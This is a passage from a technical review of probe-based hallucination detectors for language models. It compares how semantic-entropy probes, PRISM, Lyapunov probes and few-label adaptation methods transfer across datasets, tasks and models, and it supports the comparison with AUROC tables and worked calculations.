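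Pooling inflates the scores of weaker detectors even more. MiniCheck, a model built to check claims against a source, scored 0.663 on the pooled test but between 0.490 and 0.605 on the individual tasks. Response length alone had a pooled AUROC of 0.664 but averaged 0.57 across the tasks, with 0.712 on question answering, 0.515 on summaries and 0.482 on structured data.

Even the average over tasks may be somewhat too high, because each task still mixes responses from six models. GPT-4 added unsupported content in 9.3% of its responses and Mistral-7B-Instruct in 55.8%, so a probe could score higher by detecting which model wrote a response. Scoring each of the 18 combinations of task and model separately would remove the advantage from detecting either one, but each combination would contain only about 150 responses.

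On the same test set, probes trained on a large amount of data from the wrong task did worse than probes trained on a small amount from the right one. Rathmayr and colleagues trained the first group on answers to questions without a source text, using 428,619 examples for three of the observers and 100,000 for the fourth. These probes scored between 0.64 and 0.72 on the pooled RAGTruth test, less than a detector could get by recognising the task alone. The two groups differed in other ways, such as the numerical precision of the observer, so not all of the gap comes from the training data.

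Probes trained on three tasks did not always transfer to a new dataset, even on those same tasks. Rathmayr and colleagues tested the RAGTruth probes on HaluEval without further training. The table gives the range of AUROCs over four observers.

| Task | RAGTruth | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.858–0.870 | 0.837–0.943 |
| Summarisation | 0.770–0.838 | 0.643–0.704 |
| Dialogue | not included | 0.682–0.804 |

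The training data contained summaries but no dialogue, yet the probes did no better on HaluEval's summaries than on its dialogues. In this comparison, whether a task was in the training data did not predict how well the probes did on it.

*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports more discouraging results. Detectors trained on RAGTruth with Llama-2-7B's activations failed to generalise to SQuAD, even though both datasets contain questions about a supplied passage. More elaborate detectors had no clear advantage over linear probes. The paper attributes the failures to cues specific to a task or dataset. That explanation fits the summarisation results but not the good transfer to HaluEval's questions.

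### Detectors that judge other models

Some recent detectors are trained on data from several models and transfer between models more easily than between datasets. When Rathmayr and colleagues removed one of the six models that wrote the responses from the training data, the AUROC on that model's responses changed by about 0.02 at most. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) reports a similar result for probes that detect false details in long texts. A probe on Mistral-Small-24B did about equally well whether it was trained on that model's own text or on text from Llama-3.1-8B.

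Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to judge the answers of eight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. All the training answers were to questions from the exam collection MMLU. The fine-tuned model reads the question, the answer and the name of the model that wrote it, and estimates the probability that the answer is correct. It has no access to the other models' hidden states.

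Xiao and colleagues tested the detector on TriviaQA, which was not in its training data, and compared it with a model fine-tuned on TriviaQA answers. Calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probability and the share of answers that were correct, so lower is better.

| Detector | AUROC | Calibration error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model, no training | 0.839 | 0.155 | 82.7% |
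| Trained on TriviaQA | 0.895 | 0.023 | 84.4% |
| Trained on MMLU | 0.896 | 0.105 | 82.8% |
| Trained on MMLU, then recalibrated | 0.896 | 0.031 | 84.4% |

The transferred detector ranked answers as well as the one trained on TriviaQA, but its probabilities were off by about 10 percentage points on average. Xiao and colleagues corrected most of this error by using 5% of the TriviaQA data to fit a curve that maps predicted probabilities to the observed share of correct answers. This test covers only one new dataset, and both datasets depend heavily on factual knowledge.

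Much of this success probably comes from what Qwen3-8B knows about the questions rather than from a signal that the answering model produced. Showing the correctness model which option an MMLU answer chose, as well as the question, raised its accuracy by 7 points, since it could then compare the option with its own knowledge. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3-70B to judge both models' answers. Qwen, which gets more MMLU questions right, was better than Llama at judging Llama's answers.

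When Xiao and colleagues hid the answers, so that knowing the right one no longer helped, Qwen and Llama predicted Llama's success about equally well, with accuracies of 78.2% and 77.6%. They conclude that models have little privileged information about their own correctness. They fine-tuned whole models and looked only at the outputs, so their results do not rule out such information in the hidden states. The results do show that a detector can transfer to a new dataset without using a correctness signal from the model it judges.

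## Detectors built to transfer from narrow training data

Broad training improved transfer in Liu and colleagues' experiments, but labelling dozens of datasets is expensive. Some researchers instead keep the training data narrow and change what the probe predicts, what the model reads before the probe scores it, or the loss function. Most of their tests train a detector on one set of short factual questions or statements and apply it to another, so it is unclear how well the detector would work on a task that needs a different skill.

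### Predicting uncertainty instead of correctness

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, measures how much a model's answers to one question differ in meaning. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained linear probes to predict it. They sampled ten answers to each question and put two answers in the same group if a second language model judged that each implied the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" went together. If pₖ is the share of answers in group k, the semantic entropy is

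H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ.

Ten answers with the same meaning give H = 0. If five say Naples, three Rome and two Berlin, H ≈ 1.03.

Kossen and colleagues then split the questions into high and low entropy and trained a logistic regression probe to predict the group from the hidden state of a single answer. They treat a prediction of high entropy as a sign of error. Training the probe requires no correctness labels, and using it takes one answer instead of ten.

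Each probe was trained on one of four datasets and tested on the other three. Across six combinations of model and answer length, the entropy probes' AUROC for detecting errors was 0.02 to 0.11 higher than that of ordinary correctness probes. On new questions from the training dataset, the difference was only between −0.02 and +0.03, so the ordinary probes' AUROC must have fallen more on the other datasets. Computing semantic entropy from ten answers still worked better than predicting it from one.

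The four datasets were TriviaQA, Natural Questions, BioASQ and SQuAD. SQuAD questions normally come with a passage, but the prompts here contained only the question. All four therefore depend mostly on factual recall, and the test does not cover arithmetic, common sense or reading comprehension.

The comparison also varies both the training target and the layers that the probes read. Kossen and colleagues used the five adjacent layers where each kind of probe did best before transfer. In Mistral-7B, these were layers 28 to 32 for entropy probes and 12 to 16 for correctness probes. The difference in layers cannot explain the entropy probes' whole advantage, because in Llama-2-70B the two sets of layers were nearly the same and the entropy probes still did better by 0.08 in one test and 0.02 in the other.

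A detector trained to predict a model's uncertainty may transfer better than one trained to predict correctness, because uncertainty means the same thing on every task and depends only on the model. Correctness also depends on the world, and on reference answers that can be noisy. Kossen and colleagues found that hidden states predict semantic entropy, a measure of uncertainty, more accurately than they predict correctness. They also suggest that a correctness probe may learn which subjects the model knows well, which doesn't help on a dataset about other subjects.

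An entropy probe can also pick up cues of this kind. BioASQ contains many yes-or-no questions, which have low entropy because few answers are possible. In Llama-2-7B, probes predicted entropy on BioASQ very well even from early layers, probably by recognising the type of question. When TriviaQA questions came with a passage containing the answer, average entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions also fell, although its training data had no passages, so the probe does not rely on the subject of the question alone.

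Detectors trained on a target that comes from the model can still transfer poorly between skills. The verification probes in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* barely transferred from trivia to natural language inference. Probes that predicted which wrong answers the model could correct had an AUROC of only 0.63 in that direction and 0.72 from natural language inference to trivia.

### Errors that the model repeats

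If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, its semantic entropy is zero. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call a wrong answer self-consistent if 15 further samples all have the same meaning. Such an error gets the lowest possible entropy, so a correct answer can at best tie with it. If a share c of the correct answers also have zero entropy, the AUROC is c/2, which is never above 0.5. (Slightly higher scores can occur if the entropy comes from a different set of samples.)

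The table gives AUROCs for separating correct answers from each type of error, averaged over four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and two datasets, TriviaQA and SciQ.

| Detector | Repeated errors | Varying errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Correctness probe, trained on the other dataset | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Correctness probe, trained on the same dataset | 0.81 | 0.91 |
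| Correctness probe, trained on the other dataset, plus a second model | 0.83 | 0.92 |

A probe that predicted semantic entropy perfectly would miss the same repeated errors as semantic entropy itself, though Tan and colleagues did not test probes trained to predict it. Correctness probes do much better on repeated errors, even on a dataset they were not trained on. These probes had an advantage, because the wrong answers in their training data were all repeated errors too.

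The last row adds a probe on the hidden states of a second model as it reads the same answer. Models seldom share these errors. Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same wrong answer on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. With this addition, a transferred probe did slightly better than an ordinary probe trained on the target. The second model was always larger, so some of the gain may come from its greater knowledge. Trivia and science questions both need factual recall, so this does not test transfer across skills.

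Repeated errors make up a growing share of all errors as models get larger. On SciQ, their number stayed about the same or rose slightly with model size in the Qwen and Llama families, while other errors became rarer. Given the averages in the table, semantic entropy would have an overall AUROC of about 0.80 if a fifth of all errors were repeated, and 0.67 if half were.

### Asking about truth before reading the hidden state

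The hidden state at the end of a sentence mainly helps predict the next word, so much of what it contains is unrelated to whether the sentence is true. *Prompt-Guided Internal States for Hallucination Detection of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduces PRISM, a method that puts each statement inside a question about whether it is true, then trains the probe on the hidden state at the end of the question.

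They had GPT-4o write ten versions of the question and kept the one with the highest ratio

R = θᵀΣθ / (|θ|² · tr Σ),

where θ is the difference of means between true and false statements, Σ is the covariance of the hidden states and tr Σ is their total variance. R is the share of the variance that lies along the truth direction. In LLaMA-2-7B-Chat it rose from 0.07 without a question to 0.15 with the chosen one. A similar question raised the average cosine between the truth directions of different topics from 0.46 to 0.79.

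The table gives the accuracy of small neural-network probes on ready-made statements. The probes in the first row were trained on one topic and tested on five others. Those in the other rows were trained on affirmative sentences.

| Tested on | 7B, no question | 7B, PRISM | 13B, no question | 13B, PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other topics | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Negated sentences | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
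| Sentences joined by "and" | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Sentences joined by "or" | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

Zhang and colleagues chose the question using labels from all six topics, including the ones they tested on. This probably matters little, because even the worst of the ten questions raised the accuracy of a difference-of-means probe on other topics from 0.56 to 0.69.

More varied training data may work as well as the question. PRISM probes trained on one topic with the question averaged 0.79 on the other topics at layer 16 of LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. The probes in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* were trained on five topics without a question and averaged 0.83 at the same layer of Llama 2-7b. In tests by Bürger and colleagues, balanced training data was enough to handle negation.

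The PRISM probe may also simply read the model's answer to the question. At the last token the model is about to answer yes or no, so θ could point from "no" to "yes" for every topic, which would explain the higher cosines. Zhang and colleagues tried classifying statements using only the probabilities of the two words and got an accuracy of 0.62. But they counted a statement as true whenever "yes" was more probable than "no", so a threshold shift could have lowered this figure.

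PRISM also improved error detection on the model's own answers to TruthfulQA. Zhang and colleagues trained on the first fifth of the questions and tested on the rest, which cover other subjects. Under their strictest labels, PRISM raised the AUROC from 0.67 to 0.72.

None of these tests changes the skill. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, tried a related method across trivia, medical exam questions and arithmetic word problems. They replaced the written question with a few trainable vectors, which they inserted into the model's input and trained together with the probe. On new examples from the training dataset, this beat a linear probe in eight of nine combinations of Qwen3 model and dataset, by up to 0.11. They then trained on two datasets and tested on the third, using Gemma 3 12B:

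| Held-out dataset | Linear probe | With trained vectors |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.549 | 0.625 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 0.512 | 0.527 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 0.568 | 0.516 |

The same method scored between 0.73 and 0.86 with Qwen3-8B when trained on the target dataset, so the gap is probably large, although the models differ. PRISM might do better on this test because it uses a fixed question, which can't overfit to a training dataset the way trained vectors can.

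Both PRISM and entropy probes can do worse than an ordinary probe on the task they were trained on. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) trained and tested all three within each dataset. The table gives each detector's average AUROC on question answering.

| Model | Ordinary probe | Entropy probe | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
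| Qwen3-8B | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

The entropy probes do much worse here on two of the models than Kossen and colleagues' results suggest. Li and colleagues sampled five answers per question instead of ten, which may have made the entropy labels noisier.

### Penalising confidence that survives noise

In the study of dynamical systems, a system is Lyapunov stable at a point if small disturbances do not drive it far from that point. Luan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models*, propose that facts a model has learned lie in stable regions of its hidden-state space, and that hallucinations arise at the unstable boundaries of these regions.

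Their probe is a small neural network that reads three layers and outputs a confidence V(h, δ) that the model's answer is correct. Here δ is the size of a disturbance, which they create by changing words in the input or adding noise to the hidden state. They measure it as 1 minus the cosine between the hidden state before and after. The training loss is

L = L_correct + λ · E[max(0, ∂V/∂δ)].

The first term is the usual loss for predicting correctness from undisturbed hidden states. The second penalises the probe when its confidence rises as the disturbance grows.

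This penalty does not force the probe to learn which regions are stable, because the probe receives δ as an input. For example, if V = σ(θ·h + b − δ), its derivative with respect to δ is −V(1 − V), which is always negative, so the penalty is zero for any θ. When there is no disturbance (δ = 0), V is ordinary logistic regression. The smooth fall in confidence that Luan and colleagues observed in four models is therefore weak evidence for their theory. The penalty did help in practice, since removing it lowered TriviaQA scores by 3 to 5 points.

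The transfer test used TriviaQA for training, and PopQA and CoQA for testing. PopQA tests the same skill as TriviaQA, with factual questions about entities that are often obscure. CoQA contains conversational questions about a passage, so it also tests reading comprehension. The scores are areas under the precision-recall curve.

| Model | Tested on | Best untrained method | Trained on TriviaQA | Trained on target |
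|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | CoQA | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| | PopQA | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3-8B | CoQA | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| | PopQA | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Qwen-3-4B | CoQA | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| | PopQA | 0.14 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Falcon-7B | CoQA | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| | PopQA | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.61 |

Luan and colleagues report gains of 20 to 30 points over probability-based methods and a gap of 5 to 16 points to probes trained on the target. Their results vary more than these ranges, with gains of 11 to 35 points over the best untrained method and gaps of 18 and 21 points for Falcon-7B.

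Guessing gets a score equal to the share of positives, as with the PR-AUC scores of Shelmanov and colleagues, so the CoQA and PopQA results are not directly comparable. A detector that ranks equally well on two datasets will score lower on the one with a smaller share of positives. For example, a detector that flags 80% of the positives and 20% of the negatives has a precision of 0.86 if 60% of the answers are positive and 0.31 if 10% are.

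Luan and colleagues do not give these shares. If their weakest untrained method did no worse than guessing, its score is an upper limit on the share. For Qwen-3-4B, that limit is about 0.60 on CoQA and 0.10 on PopQA. Measured from these limits as chance levels, the transferred probe covered 34% of the distance to a perfect score on CoQA and 43% on PopQA. The PopQA score of 0.49 looks poor but may therefore be the better result.

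The transfer test did not include an ordinary correctness probe, so it cannot show whether the stability penalty improved transfer. Ordinary probes sometimes transfer well between datasets like these. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) tests their transfer on three datasets, including PopQA, and measures how much more accurate a probe is than always guessing the more common label. For a Llama model, the margin was 18.9 points before transfer and 15.2 after. For Qwen and Gemma models, the average margin after transfer was negative, and Gemma's sharpest drops were on PopQA.

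### Adapting a detector with a few labels

Xiao and colleagues showed that a few labelled answers from the new task can recalibrate a detector's probabilities. Such labels can also improve its ranking of answers.

*Adaptive Transfer of Representational Signatures for LLM Reliability Detection* (2026) proposes AdaST, a method that uses learned weights to combine linear detectors from other domains with one trained on the target domain. In tests on hallucinations and on the correctness of reasoning steps, transfer helped most when there were few target labels. As the number of labels grew, AdaST gave more weight to the detector trained on the target domain.

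A simple calculation shows why this should happen. Suppose that the transferred probe direction differs from the best one for the target by a squared distance B. The direction learned from n target labels has no systematic error, but its random error has an expected squared size of V/n. The weighted average of the two with the smallest expected error gives the target's own direction a weight of

B / (B + V/n).

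With B = 1 and V = 100, this weight is 0.2 for 25 labels, 0.5 for 100 and 0.8 for 400.

*From Signals to Transfer* (2026) reports that, for many kinds of probe input, detection reached a satisfactory level with about 128 to 256 training examples, so transfer may matter most for tasks with fewer than a few hundred labels. It also describes cases where a transferred probe did better than one trained on the target task. Some probe inputs summarise the differences between layers in a single number, and the probe mainly has to learn whether a high value indicates a right or a wrong answer. A probe trained on an unrepresentative set of examples can learn this backwards.

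Another approach adapts the model instead of the probe. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) uses a separate observer model to detect unsupported statements, as Rathmayr and colleagues do. Fine-tuning the observer on correct text from the target domain, then retraining the probe on the original labelled data, raised F1 from 0.75 to 0.89 with Gemma-2-9B. This required no new hallucination labels, but someone still has to know that the fine-tuning text is correct.
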